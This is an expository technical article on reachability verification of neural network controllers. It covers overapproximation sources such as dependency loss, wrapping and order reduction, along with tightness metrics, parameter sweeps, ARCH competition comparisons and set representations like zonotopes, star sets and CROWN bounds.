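# Precision and computation cost in reachability verification of neural network controllers

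## What a reachability verifier computes and why it overestimates

Reachability verification is a family of mathematical methods for proving that a system steered by a neural network behaves safely from every starting state in a given range. A verifier begins with the set of all allowed initial states and computes, for each period, a set that contains every state the system could then be in. If none of these sets overlaps an unsafe region, such as the space an obstacle occupies, no trajectory enters that region. Simulation follows one starting state at a time, so no finite number of runs covers a whole range. Researchers have applied reachability methods to models of cruise controllers, aircraft and wheeled robots, with tools such as CORA, JuliaReach and NNV.

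The computed reachable sets are nearly always larger than the true ones. This excess can prevent the verifier from proving that a safe system is safe, and reducing it takes more computing time and memory. The user's settings affect both the excess and the computation required, so knowing where the excess comes from helps in choosing them.

### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers such as position and speed, and its motion follows a differential equation

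x′ = f(x, u, w),

where x′ is the rate of change of the state, u is the control input, and w is a disturbance such as wind, of which the user knows only the range. The controller is a neural network N. At fixed times the network reads the state and computes u = N(x), and the plant receives that same u until the next reading. One such period is a control step. Plant and network together form a neural network control system. Its reachable set at time t consists of all states the system can be in at t, over every allowed initial state and disturbance.

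The network itself consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result z. Three activation functions matter here:

- ReLU: max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and z itself otherwise
- sigmoid: 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth curve rising from 0 to 1
- hyperbolic tangent (tanh): (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)), a similar curve rising from −1 to 1.

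### One control step, computed with sets

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) describes the computation for one control step. Other tools use different kinds of sets, but many follow the same outline.

1. Enclose the network's outputs. The verifier passes the current set of states R through the network, layer by layer, and obtains a set Y that contains every control input the network can produce from R.
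2. Join the two sets. Each state needs its control input beside it, so the verifier forms a combined set of pairs (x, u).
3. Enclose the plant's motion. Since u stays constant during the control step, the verifier treats it as an extra state variable with u′ = 0, and any method for enclosing the solutions of differential equations then applies. The method yields one set for the instant at which the control step ends and another for all the instants within it.
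4. Drop u from both sets. The end set becomes the starting set of the next control step. The verifier checks the other one against the unsafe region, because a trajectory could clip an obstacle between two readings.

The rest of this section uses a small example. The plant is x′ = u with control steps of one second, so the next state is x + u. The network has two ReLU neurons and outputs u = −½ ReLU(x) + ½ ReLU(−x), which equals −x/2 for every x. Each control step therefore halves the state. Starting from the interval [−1, 1], the true reachable set after ten steps is roughly [−0.001, 0.001].

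### What an enclosure proves

An enclosure, or over-approximation, is a computed set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set. Its tightness is how little it exceeds that set. A verifier is sound if every set it computes is an enclosure. The proof of soundness is a short induction, which *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) writes out for a system that moves in discrete steps. Let Φ be the exact map from one state to the next. The verifier replaces Φ with a simpler map q and adds a set E large enough to cover the difference between Φ and q. The first computed set is exact. If the set at step k contains all the reachable states, then its image under Φ contains all the states reachable at step k + 1, and the next computed set contains that image because of E. The argument holds however crude q is, provided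 that E covers the error, so a careless choice of settings can make the enclosure looser but can't make the proof wrong.

A verifier proves that the system avoids an unsafe region by showing that the enclosure never intersects it, and that the system reaches a goal region by showing that the enclosure lies entirely inside it.

If an enclosure partly overlaps the unsafe region, it doesn't show whether the system is safe, because the overlap may contain a state that the system can reach or only states that the approximation added. (An enclosure wholly inside the unsafe region would prove a violation, but users rarely see this.) Xie and Alanwar's method therefore returns either "proven" or "unknown", and they point out that "unknown" occurs for both safe and unsafe systems. Some verifiers have a third result. For example, alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe for control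 engineers in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", where "falsified" means that a real violation exists.

Not all tools use these words in the same way. The algorithm in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) returns "false" when its refined enclosure still intersects the unsafe region. That is an "unknown" in the sense above, since the system may well be safe.

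### Why verifiers do not compute the exact set

Computing the exact output set of a ReLU network is hard because of the number of cases. Each ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. For any one pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly decide whether an output is reachable. But v neurons allow up to 2^v patterns, and the exact output set can have as many convex pieces. One pendulum controller in the benchmarks of Kochdumper and colleagues has 50 ReLU neurons, which allows about 10^15 pieces after a single control step. Their enclosure method verifies the same system in about a second.

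No method is likely to avoid this growth on every network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the original proof that reachability through a ReLU network is NP-complete, even with one hidden layer and one output. No known method solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time in the worst case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Approximation is hard too. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it is NP-hard to distinguish a network whose smallest output is zero from one whose smallest output is above zero by a wide margin, even with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers at most four neurons wide. So unless every NP problem can be solved in polynomial time, a verifier that is fast on all networks must give loose bounds on some of them.

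Reachability becomes harder to decide when the control step is repeated. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a ReLU network of width four whose output becomes its next input, as in a control loop. If the number of repetitions is unbounded, reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. If the number is bounded and the bound is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) had already proved undecidability for a plant that only copies the control input into the state. Set-based verifiers of the kind described here therefore check a fixed number of control steps.

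These are all worst-case results. They rule out a method that is exact and fast in every case, but they give little information about how tight an enclosure can be for a particular controller.

### Approximating the neurons and the plant

A verifier replaces each activation function by something simpler over the range of inputs that the neuron can receive. Take a ReLU neuron with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive. A common choice is a straight line of slope u/(u − l) with a band around it wide enough to contain the ReLU curve. For z in [−1, 1] this gives

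ReLU(z) = z/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4.

If the input range does not include zero, a ReLU neuron is linear over it and a straight line approximates it without error. Over the range [−w, w], the error band is ±w/4. The band widens with the range, so a looser set entering the network makes the approximation of the network looser too. Sigmoid and tanh curve everywhere, so a straight line always leaves some error.

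In the small example, the errors of the two neurons add up to ±1/4, so u = −x/2 ± 1/4. The next state is x + u = x/2 ± 1/4, and the verifier obtains [−0.75, 0.75], but the true set is [−0.5, 0.5]. At every later step the enclosure shrinks by a quarter instead of by half, though a proof may only require that it shrinks.

Computing the plant's motion also introduces error. Most methods divide the control step into shorter time steps of length h and use a Taylor expansion, a polynomial in h built from f and its derivatives. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang, 2026) gives the standard form, which is the first k terms of the expansion, evaluated at the start of the time step, plus a remainder h^k f^[k](F). Here f^[k] is the k-th Taylor coefficient, and F is a rough enclosure of all states during the time step, which the verifier has to find first. For x′ = −x, starting at x = 1 with h =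 0.1 and k = 2, the first two terms give 0.9. With F = [0.9, 1], the remainder lies in [0.0045, 0.005], so the enclosure is [0.9045, 0.905], which contains the true value, 0.90484. Halving h divides the factor h² in the remainder by four but doubles the number of time steps.

Some published proofs leave this error out by defining the system under study as a discretised plant. Xie and Alanwar state openly that their certificates hold for a map that advances the plant by one fixed numerical step. They explain that covering continuous motion would also require an enclosure of the discretisation error, which is of order h^5 for their scheme, and another enclosure for the times within each step. Readers should check which of the two systems a result concerns.

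### Lost dependency

Let x lie in [−1, 1]. Then x − x is zero. Interval arithmetic, which computes with upper and lower bounds only, gives

[−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2],

because the bounds carry no record that both terms are the same number. The link between quantities that stem from the same uncertain value is their dependency, and any computation that drops it has to allow for combinations that cannot occur.

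This loss is especially harmful in a control loop, because the controller works by making u depend on x. Suppose a verifier stores only intervals in the small example. Both ReLU neurons have outputs in [0, 1], so the verifier computes [−0.5, 0.5] for u, which is the exact range. But it then adds [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] as if x and u were unrelated, and gets [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. The upper bound comes from pairing x = 1 with u = 0.5, which pushes the state in the wrong direction and which this network never outputs at x = 1. The straight-line approximation gave a looser range for u, [−0.75, 0.75], but a much tighter range for the next state, because it kept the term −x/2.

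| Half-width of the set, starting from 1 | After 1 control step | After 10 control steps |
|---|---|---|
| True reachable set | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Straight-line approximation, dependency kept | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Intervals, dependency lost | 1.5 | 57.7 |

To keep the dependency between state and input, a verifier writes both in terms of the same uncertain factors, for instance x = a and u = −a/2 plus an error term, with a in [−1, 1]. The dependency is most easily lost in the second step of the cycle, when the verifier joins the sets. It is lost, for example, if one tool handles the network, another handles the plant, and they exchange only bounds. Kochdumper and colleagues join their sets in a way that preserves the shared factors. They attribute part of the looseness of JuliaReach, an older tool, to dependencies that it loses when converting one kind of set into another.

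### The wrapping effect

Even with a perfect model of the motion, a verifier has to store each result in a fixed kind of set. If that kind of set does not fit the true shape, the stored set is too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. The growth from repeating this enclosure is called the wrapping effect.

The classic example, due to the mathematician Ramon Moore, is a system that rotates every state by 45 degrees per step, starting from the square with corners (±1, ±1). The true reachable set stays a square of the same size and only changes orientation. After one step its corners lie on the axes at distance √2 from the centre, so the smallest axis-aligned box around it is [−√2, √2] in both directions. The corners of that box contain no reachable states, but the verifier keeps only the box, so it rotates them too. Each step multiplies the box's sides by √2 and doubles its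 area. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the box has sides 16 times as long and 256 times the area.

Shorter steps do not fix this. Zhang gives the growth per step as cos θ + sin θ for a rotation by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees. Sixteen steps of 22.5 degrees therefore lengthen the sides by a factor of about 72 over the full turn, and the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps shrink further. In this example, the number of times the verifier re-encloses the set matters more than the accuracy of each step.

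Rotation is not a special case, and neither is a system that merely keeps its size. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, iterated a stable digital filter in interval arithmetic:

x_n = 1.8 x_(n−1) − 0.9 x_(n−2) + a small bounded input.

The true values settle near 14. The computed interval is 0.1 wide at the first step, 117 wide at the tenth and about 320,000 wide at the twentieth. The minus sign on the 0.9 coefficient stabilises the filter, but interval widths add whatever the sign, so they grow as if the coefficients were 1.8 and +0.9.

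One remedy is to enclose the set less often. Rauh, Lahme and colleagues (2023) observe in *Offline and Online Use of Interval and Set-Based Approaches for Control* that, for a fixed linear system, one can first multiply the matrices of all the steps and then apply the product once to the initial set. Eight rotations by 45 degrees multiply to the identity, so the excess disappears. They add that no such general solution exists for nonlinear systems. Another remedy is to use a set that can turn with the motion. Zhang covered Moore's rotating square with small boxes to a fixed accuracy. When the underlying computation kept track of orientation, 85 boxes were enough at every stage of a full turn. Without orientation tracking, the number of boxes kept rising.

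### Order reduction

Sets that turn with the motion and keep dependencies need more storage. Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes, two widely used kinds, describe a set as a centre plus a sum of scaled vectors called generators. Each generator is scaled by an uncertain factor or, in a polynomial zonotope, by a product of such factors. Every approximation error adds generators, and nonlinear operations multiply their number. When Kochdumper and colleagues apply a quadratic approximation to a polynomial zonotope with h generators built from shared factors, the result can have h(h + 3)/2 of them. Ten such generators can therefore become 65 after one layer and 2,210 after the next.

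Verifiers therefore apply order reduction, which replaces the set with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. They commonly do this by replacing the shortest generators with an axis-aligned box that encloses their sum. The generators (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), for example, sum to a small tilted square, and the box around it has twice the area, so each reduction of this kind is a small instance of wrapping. The box also has new factors that are unconnected to the initial state, so the verifier loses the dependency that the old factors recorded. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) describes the same trade-off between precision and computation for a related kind of set, where a limit on the number of independent symbols determines the amount of computation. Under a low limit each control step is quick, but in a long run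 the verifier may reduce the set hundreds of times, and every later step starts from the enlarged result.

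## Measuring tightness and cost before changing a setting

A finer setting may not tighten the enclosure enough to prove anything new. Before changing a setting, a user needs to know how far the current enclosure exceeds the true reachable set and how much computation the current run takes. The user should run a few simulations even before measuring these.

### Simulate before refining

If any allowed initial state leads to a violation, the property is false and every enclosure contains that violation, so the result remains "unknown" at any precision. Simulation often finds such violations in seconds.

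Each year, developers run their verifiers on shared problems in the ARCH competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for two controllers of a double pendulum. The controller named "more robust" violates its specification, which allows a smaller range of states than the other controller's. The tool CROWN-Reach found the violation in 1.2 seconds by simulating from the corner of the initial set where all four state variables are largest. Proving the other controller safe took CROWN-Reach 67 seconds and JuliaReach 14 minutes.

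CORA automates this order of work. It first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with sets so that numerical error cannot cause a false alarm. It attempts a proof only if no run fails. Random starting points can miss the corners of the initial set, so a user should add all of them, which means 64 corners for six uncertain variables.

Simulations also indicate how much precision a proof will need, because no enclosure can stay further from the unsafe region than the closest simulated trajectory. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, a model car must reach a goal region within 10 seconds, and simulated runs reach it only at the very end of that time. JuliaReach's developers therefore evaluated their enclosure at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the whole last time interval, which gave a tighter set.

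### Width, volume and distance

The most useful measure is usually the width of the enclosure in the direction of the specification. For a direction d, this is the largest value of d·x over the enclosure minus the smallest. In the competition's cruise-control benchmark, a car must keep a safe distance from the car ahead, which means that

m = x_lead − x_ego − 1.4 v_ego − 10

must never fall below zero. Here x_lead and x_ego are the positions of the two cars, and v_ego is the speed of the car behind. The proof succeeds if the smallest value of m over the enclosure, the margin, is at least zero. Over the initial set, m runs from 26.7 to 48. Of that width of 21.3, 20 comes from the uncertain position of the lead car, and no setting can remove it. Width alone therefore does not measure looseness, but a change in width between two runs on the same problem does show a change in looseness.

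Which tool gives the tighter enclosure can depend on the variable. In *RINO*, Goubault and Putot (2022) compared their tool of the same name with Verisig 2.0 on a two-variable system called B1. With a tanh controller, Verisig's final enclosure was 15% narrower than RINO's in the first variable and 2.9 times as wide in the second. The better result depends on which variable the specification restricts. The other variables are still worth checking, because looseness in them can spread to the restricted one at a later control step.

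Volume combines all directions in one number, which hides such differences and exaggerates small ones. An enclosure that is 10% too wide in each of 12 dimensions has 3.1 times the true volume. If the initial set fixes some variables, as the competition's quadrotor benchmark does for six of twelve, its volume is zero and ratios to it are undefined. Volume can also be slow to compute. The exact formula for a zonotope in n dimensions adds up one determinant for every choice of n generators, and 100 generators in 12 dimensions allow about 10^15 choices. Users often compute the volume of the bounding box instead, which ignores the set's shape.

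The Hausdorff distance between two sets A and B is the larger of two numbers: the greatest distance from a point of A to the nearest point of B, and the same with A and B swapped. If A encloses B, the second number is zero. In the one-dimensional example with the halving controller, the Hausdorff distance between the enclosure [−0.75, 0.75] and the true set [−0.5, 0.5] is 0.25. One protruding corner can determine the value, even if it points away from the unsafe region. The value also depends on the choice of units when the state mixes metres with radians.

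### Estimates from samples

Measuring looseness requires the true set, which is unknown, so researchers often put simulated states in its place. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, draw the smallest axis-aligned box around the simulated states and compute

looseness = (area of the enclosure) / (area of the box) − 1.

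They warn that simulation can miss reachable states, which makes the box around the samples too small and the score too high. If the true set is itself a box and N samples are drawn uniformly at random from it, they span on average (N − 1)/(N + 1) of each side. In 12 dimensions, the box around 100 samples covers about 79% of the true volume, so even an exact enclosure would score about 0.27 instead of 0. With 1,000 samples, it would score about 0.02.

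The score can also be too low, because a box fits a tilted set badly. Moore's square fills only half of its bounding box after rotating 45 degrees, so an exact enclosure would score −0.5, and an enclosure with twice the true area could score zero.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) uses the convex hull of the states reached from a grid of 1,000 initial points. The hull follows tilted shapes better, but a grid of 1,000 points has about 32 values per variable in two dimensions and only about three per variable in six dimensions.

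Reported gains based on such ratios need careful interpretation. Everett, Habibi and How reported sets ten times tighter than those of an older method, Reach-SDP, in half the time. In a later paper, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), Everett, Habibi and colleagues reported sets five times tighter than Reach-SDP's in 1/150 of the time. In the earlier comparison, only the new method split the initial set, into 16 pieces, so the tenfold gain reflects both the method and the splitting.

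Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, put a bound on the sampling error. Their algorithm, ε-RandUP, simulates M random initial states, takes the convex hull of the final states and pads it by a distance ε. The bound needs a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that two final states are never more than L times as far apart as their initial states. Let D be the number of balls of radius ε/(2L) that it takes to cover the boundary of the initial set, and let each sample land in any given ball with probability at least Λ. A ball stays empty with probability at most (1 − Λ)^M, so all D balls receive a sample with probability at least

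1 − D(1 − Λ)^M.

In that case every boundary point is within ε/L of a sample, and the final states of the two points are at most ε apart. The padded hull then contains the whole reachable set, provided the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the initial set.

Suppose L = 1, ε = 0.02, and the samples are drawn from the boundary of a square initial set with sides of 0.5. About 100 balls cover the boundary, and Λ is 0.01. With 1,400 samples, the probability of failure is at most 0.00008. This agrees with Lew and colleagues, who give a failure probability of 0.0001 for 1,400 samples on a small neural network controller. If L were 5, a failure probability of at most 0.0001 would take about 7,700 samples, and the number rises much faster with L in higher dimensions.

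When the guarantee holds, the true width in any direction exceeds the unpadded hull's width by at most 2ε, which bounds how far a sample-based figure can overstate looseness. Lew and colleagues used a million unpadded samples as ground truth. They found that the excess of ReachLP, Everett and colleagues' method, grew with the number of control steps, while that of the sampled sets did not. The padded hull's guarantee is only probabilistic, so the hull can be used to measure an enclosure's tightness but can't replace the proof.

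### Inner enclosures

An inner enclosure is a computed set that lies inside the true reachable set. Together with an ordinary, outer enclosure, it gives guaranteed bounds on the true set from both sides. RINO computes both enclosures from bounds on slopes. Suppose a function f acts on an interval with centre c and radius r, and its slope stays between positive numbers s and S. By the mean-value theorem, the range of f contains [f(c) − sr, f(c) + sr] and lies inside [f(c) − Sr, f(c) + Sr].

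For f(x) = x + 0.1x² on [0, 1], the slope lies between 1 and 1.2, and f(0.5) = 0.525. The inner interval is [0.025, 1.025], with width 1, and the outer interval is [−0.075, 1.125], with width 1.2. A user can conclude that the outer interval is at most 1.2 times as wide as the true range without knowing that the true range is [0, 1.1].

The inner and outer enclosures sometimes bound the true width closely and sometimes give no useful bound. On a cruise-control system, RINO's outer enclosure for the position of the controlled car was 1.14 wide and the inner one 0.84, so the outer one was at most 1.35 times too wide. On B1 with a sigmoid controller, the outer enclosure for the first variable was four times as wide as the inner one (0.052 against 0.013). Goubault and Putot's simulated states nearly filled the outer enclosure, so most of the gap came from the inner one being too small. With a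 tanh controller on the same system, the inner enclosure was empty.

Inner enclosures can also prove violations. Goubault and Putot consider the requirement that the first variable of B1 never exceeds 1. The outer enclosure crosses that limit, which only suggests a violation, but the inner one crosses it too, so some reachable state must violate the requirement. This works best when the specification concerns a single variable, because the joint inner enclosure of both variables can be empty even if each variable has a non-empty one. This can happen in B1 once its reachable states lie almost on a curve.

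### Time, memory and effort

Wall-clock time depends on more than the settings. RINO mostly ran 20 to 30% slower inside Docker, which packages a program with its software environment, and in one case 80% slower. Goubault and Putot attribute this to slow file access on their Mac. Wall-clock time also depends on whether a tool runs computations in parallel. On TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring, JuliaReach analysed 240 pieces of the initial set one after another, although it could have analysed them in parallel.

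The user's records need a separate column for memory, because running out of it ends the analysis. The tool ReachNN* ran out of memory on a TORA problem when Goubault and Putot used a computer with 16 GB. The ARCH server has 995 GB, so settings that work there may fail on a laptop.

Counting set operations or optimisation problems measures computation independently of the machine, but one operation can take far longer than another. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) reports that, on a small system, its method solved 74 optimisation problems in 10 seconds and ReachLipBnB solved 24 in 2.5 seconds. On a quadrotor, the paper's averages imply about 426 problems in 214 seconds for its method and 192 in 2,170 seconds for ReachLipBnB. Counts are more useful for comparing settings within one tool. For example, halving the time step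 doubles the number of plant computations but not the number of network computations, which the control step fixes.

Published run times also exclude the time users spend tuning settings. JuliaReach's error tolerance in the competition ranges from 10^−9 to 0.5 depending on the benchmark, and the published time covers only the run with the chosen value. If a user needed 20 attempts of 14 minutes each to find settings for the double pendulum, those attempts would take nearly five hours in total.

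### What the ARCH competition can and cannot compare

The 2026 competition for neural network control systems had 12 benchmarks and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The organisers ran every tool on the same server, and each team chose its own settings. The organisers published verdicts and times but no measure of tightness, and said they did not aim to rank the tools. The selected results below show why a ranking would be difficult.

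| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown, 10 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown, 6 s | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s |
| Single pendulum | verified, 4.1 s | verified, 0.6 s | verified, 4.1 s |

CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but its short time on the double pendulum is for a proof it did not finish. Giving every tool the same settings would not make the comparison fairer. When Goubault and Putot ran Verisig 2.0 with RINO's time step of 0.05, it stopped on 10 of 12 problems because its sets had become too imprecise. It completed all of them with its own smaller steps.

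Computation times can also change while precision stays the same. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) includes the previous year's results for the same benchmarks and hardware. After those earlier results, JuliaReach's developers rewrote their Taylor-model libraries, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. With the same tolerances, polynomial orders and splits, JuliaReach's time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on TORA and from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum. Three other benchmarks became slower, including spacecraft docking, which went from 4.5 to 7.5 seconds. Verdicts across the returning tools stayed essentially the same. A user who changed a setting and upgraded the software at the same time could easily attribute the difference in time to the wrong change.

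Tools can also solve different versions of the same benchmark. immrax assumes continuous feedback, in which the network updates its output at every instant instead of once per control step. Its very short times, such as 0.12 seconds for cruise control, are therefore for a different problem. The single pendulum violates its specification under continuous feedback, while the other three tools verified the version with control steps. The organisers name attitude control, a rotating rigid body, as the second benchmark where immrax's result differs. Their 2026 table lists it as falsified, but the accompanying text describes it as verified. The 2025 organisers explain that immrax found a counterexample. Some other results, such as CORA's for a pole balanced on a cart, are for reduced initial sets.

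### A template for a parameter sweep

A user can avoid most of these difficulties by comparing a tool only with itself.

1. Fix the software version, the hardware, the number of processor cores, the initial set and the specification. Simulate, and stop if a run violates the specification.
2. Run the current settings. Record the width in the direction of the specification, the margin, the verdict, the time and the peak memory.
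3. Change one setting, for instance by halving or doubling it, and run again.
4. Compute the marginal gain, (old width − new width) / (new time − old time), which is the width removed per extra second.
5. Repeat short runs several times. CROWN-Reach's time on the quadrotor differed by less than 1% between 2025 and 2026, but one of its runs that lasted a fraction of a second took nearly four times as long in 2026.

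Goubault and Putot's data for two time steps can fill in such a record. Here B1 uses its sigmoid controller, and B3, another two-variable system, uses a tanh controller. The limits on the first variable, x₁, are invented for this example, and the verdicts depend on them.

| System and limit at the final time | Time step | Width of x₁ | Time | Verdict | Width removed per extra second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
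| B3, x₁ ≤ 0.252 | 0.05 | 0.0274 | 1.67 s | unknown | |
| B3, x₁ ≤ 0.252 | 0.01 | 0.0256 | 10.83 s | verified | 0.0002 |
| B1, x₁ ≤ 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.0518 | 0.77 s | verified | |
| B1, x₁ ≤ 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.0943 | 3.62 s | unknown | −0.015 |

On B3, the smaller time step narrowed the enclosure by 6.5% and took 6.5 times as long. This was a small gain for the extra time, but it changed the verdict because the first run had missed the limit by only 0.001. On B1, the smaller step made the enclosure 82% wider, and the proof that had succeeded with the larger step failed.

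The marginal gain helps a user decide which setting to try next if all the widths are measured in the same direction and at the same moment. But changing one setting at a time can miss settings that help only in combination. For example, a higher polynomial order may bring no gain if a low limit on the number of generators causes the extra terms to be discarded. A setting that brought no gain is therefore worth trying again after the others have changed.

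## Choosing among boxes, zonotopes, star sets and unions

A verifier's set representation is worth choosing before its other settings, because it limits what they can achieve. For example, a box cannot represent the control input's dependence on the state, however short the time step. The sets compared here have flat sides, whereas Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes can also have curved ones.

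### Four convex sets and their operations

Four kinds of convex set are common:

- Interval, or box: all x with l ≤ x ≤ u in every coordinate.
- Zonotope: all points c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, where each factor β_i lies in [−1, 1].
- Constrained zonotope: the same, but the factors must also satisfy linear equations Aβ = b.
- Star set: all points c + α₁v₁ + … + α_q v_q whose factors satisfy linear inequalities Cα ≤ d.

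Verifiers rely mainly on three set operations. The first is an affine map, because a layer's weights and biases turn x into Wx + b. The second is the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of another and accounts for independent disturbances to the state. The third is intersection with a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. Exact analysis needs this operation because a ReLU neuron treats positive and negative inputs differently.

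| Set | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Half-space intersection | Finding the range in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | enclosure | exact | enclosure | a sum |
| Zonotope | exact | exact | enclosure | a sum |
| Constrained zonotope, star set | exact | exact | exact | a linear program |

The verifier applies a linear map W to a zonotope by multiplying the centre c and every generator g_i by W. It forms a Minkowski sum by adding the centres and keeping the generators of both sets. The range in a direction d is d·c plus or minus the sum of all |d·g_i|. Computation grows in proportion to the number of generators. With 12 state variables and 100 generators, a zonotope takes 1,212 numbers to store, and a 12 × 12 linear map takes 14,544 multiplications. A box takes 24 numbers and 288 multiplications.

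A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it can't be a triangle. A constrained zonotope removes this restriction by adding equations between the factors. For example, the square x = β₁, y = β₂ becomes a triangle if we add a third factor that doesn't affect x or y and require β₁ + β₂ + β₃ = −1. Since β₃ is at least −1, β₁ + β₂ can't exceed zero, which leaves the half of the square on or below the diagonal x + y = 0. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that constrained zonotopes can represent any convex polytope, meaning any bounded convex set with flat sides. Bounded star sets can represent the same shapes.

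Linear maps still take little computation for star sets, because they change only c and the vectors v_i, not the constraints. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that mapping a polytope stored as a list of half-spaces takes more computation. Finding the range of a star set takes more computation than mapping it, since each bound requires a linear program. A star set can also take a lot of storage, on the order of 100,000 numbers in the vehicle model of *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025). That paper replaces the star set with a zonotope described by two numbers per dimension, which is only enough to describe a box.

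Boxes record no dependency between variables, while zonotopes, star sets and unions record linear dependency through shared factors if the tool keeps track of those factors. A Minkowski sum treats its two sets as independent, so it is exact for adding a disturbance to the state but not for adding a control input, which depends on the state.

### One ReLU layer with a box, a zonotope and a star set

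The halving controller introduced earlier has a layer of two neurons, y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output u = −y₁/2 + y₂/2. For x in [−1, 1], as before, both neurons are undecided, meaning that their inputs can be positive or negative.

The box stores [0, 1] for each neuron. The zonotope stores

x = a, y₁ = a/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4, y₂ = −a/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4,

with a, e₁ and e₂ in [−1, 1]. The star set stores x, y₁ and y₂ as factors with three inequalities per neuron. For the first neuron these are

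y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x, y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2,

which describe the smallest triangle around the ReLU curve. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) uses this triangle, which adds one new variable for each undecided neuron.

| Width of | True | Box | Zonotope | Star set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, y₁ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Control input, u | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Next state, x + u | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
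| Next state with doubled output weights, x − y₁ + y₂ | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The zonotope's symmetric band includes negative outputs that a ReLU cannot produce. The star set excludes them and gives the exact width in the first three rows.

In the last row, the controller outputs u = −x and brings every state to zero in one step. The star set does not capture this because it bounds each neuron separately. For example, it contains the point x = 0, y₁ = 0.5, y₂ = 0, although both neurons output zero at x = 0.

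### Affine bounds from CROWN

CROWN, the method underlying alpha-beta-CROWN, bounds a network's output above and below by affine functions of its input (linear functions plus a constant). For an undecided neuron with input z in [l, u], CROWN uses the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l) and a lower line αz, for any α from 0 to 1.

The method works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces every neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line and every neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line. It then substitutes the weights of the previous layer and repeats this until only the network's input remains. For the halving controller this gives

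u ≤ −αx/2 + (1 − x)/4.

With α = 1, the bound is u ≤ 1/4 − 3x/4, so the next state x + u is at most 1/4 + x/4, which never exceeds 0.5. The lower bound is symmetric, so CROWN gives the exact range of the next state, ±0.5. With α = 1/2 it gives ±0.75, the same as the zonotope, and with α = 0 it gives the looser bound ±1.

According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. However, CROWN needs the input range of each neuron before it can draw the lines that bound the neuron's activation function. Running the same pass from each neuron gives the tightest ranges, but the number of passes then grows with the number of neurons.

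*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* uses affine bounds on the control inputs to bound the next state. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c, where x⁺ is the next state, and the verifier needs the largest value of d·x⁺. The verifier replaces each control input with its upper affine bound if increasing that input increases d·x⁺, and with its lower bound otherwise. The resulting expression is affine in x, so one linear program can maximize it over the current set. Using only the largest and smallest values of each control input would lose the dependency between the inputs and the state, as the box did above.

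The paper compares this method, ReachLP, with Reach-SDP on a double integrator (a mass that the controller pushes along a line). Reach-SDP uses semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that takes more computation.

| Method | Time | Looseness score |
|---|---|---|
| ReachLP | 0.63 s | 848 |
| Reach-SDP | 20.3 s | 206 |
| ReachLP, initial set in 16 pieces | 9.9 s | 19.9 |
| Reach-SDP, initial set in 16 pieces | 347 s | 19.4 |

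Splitting almost removed the difference in tightness between ReachLP and Reach-SDP, but the difference in computation time remained. Network depth also affected ReachLP's computation time far less. Going from one hidden layer to ten raised it from 0.6 to 0.74 seconds, while Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds with ten layers.

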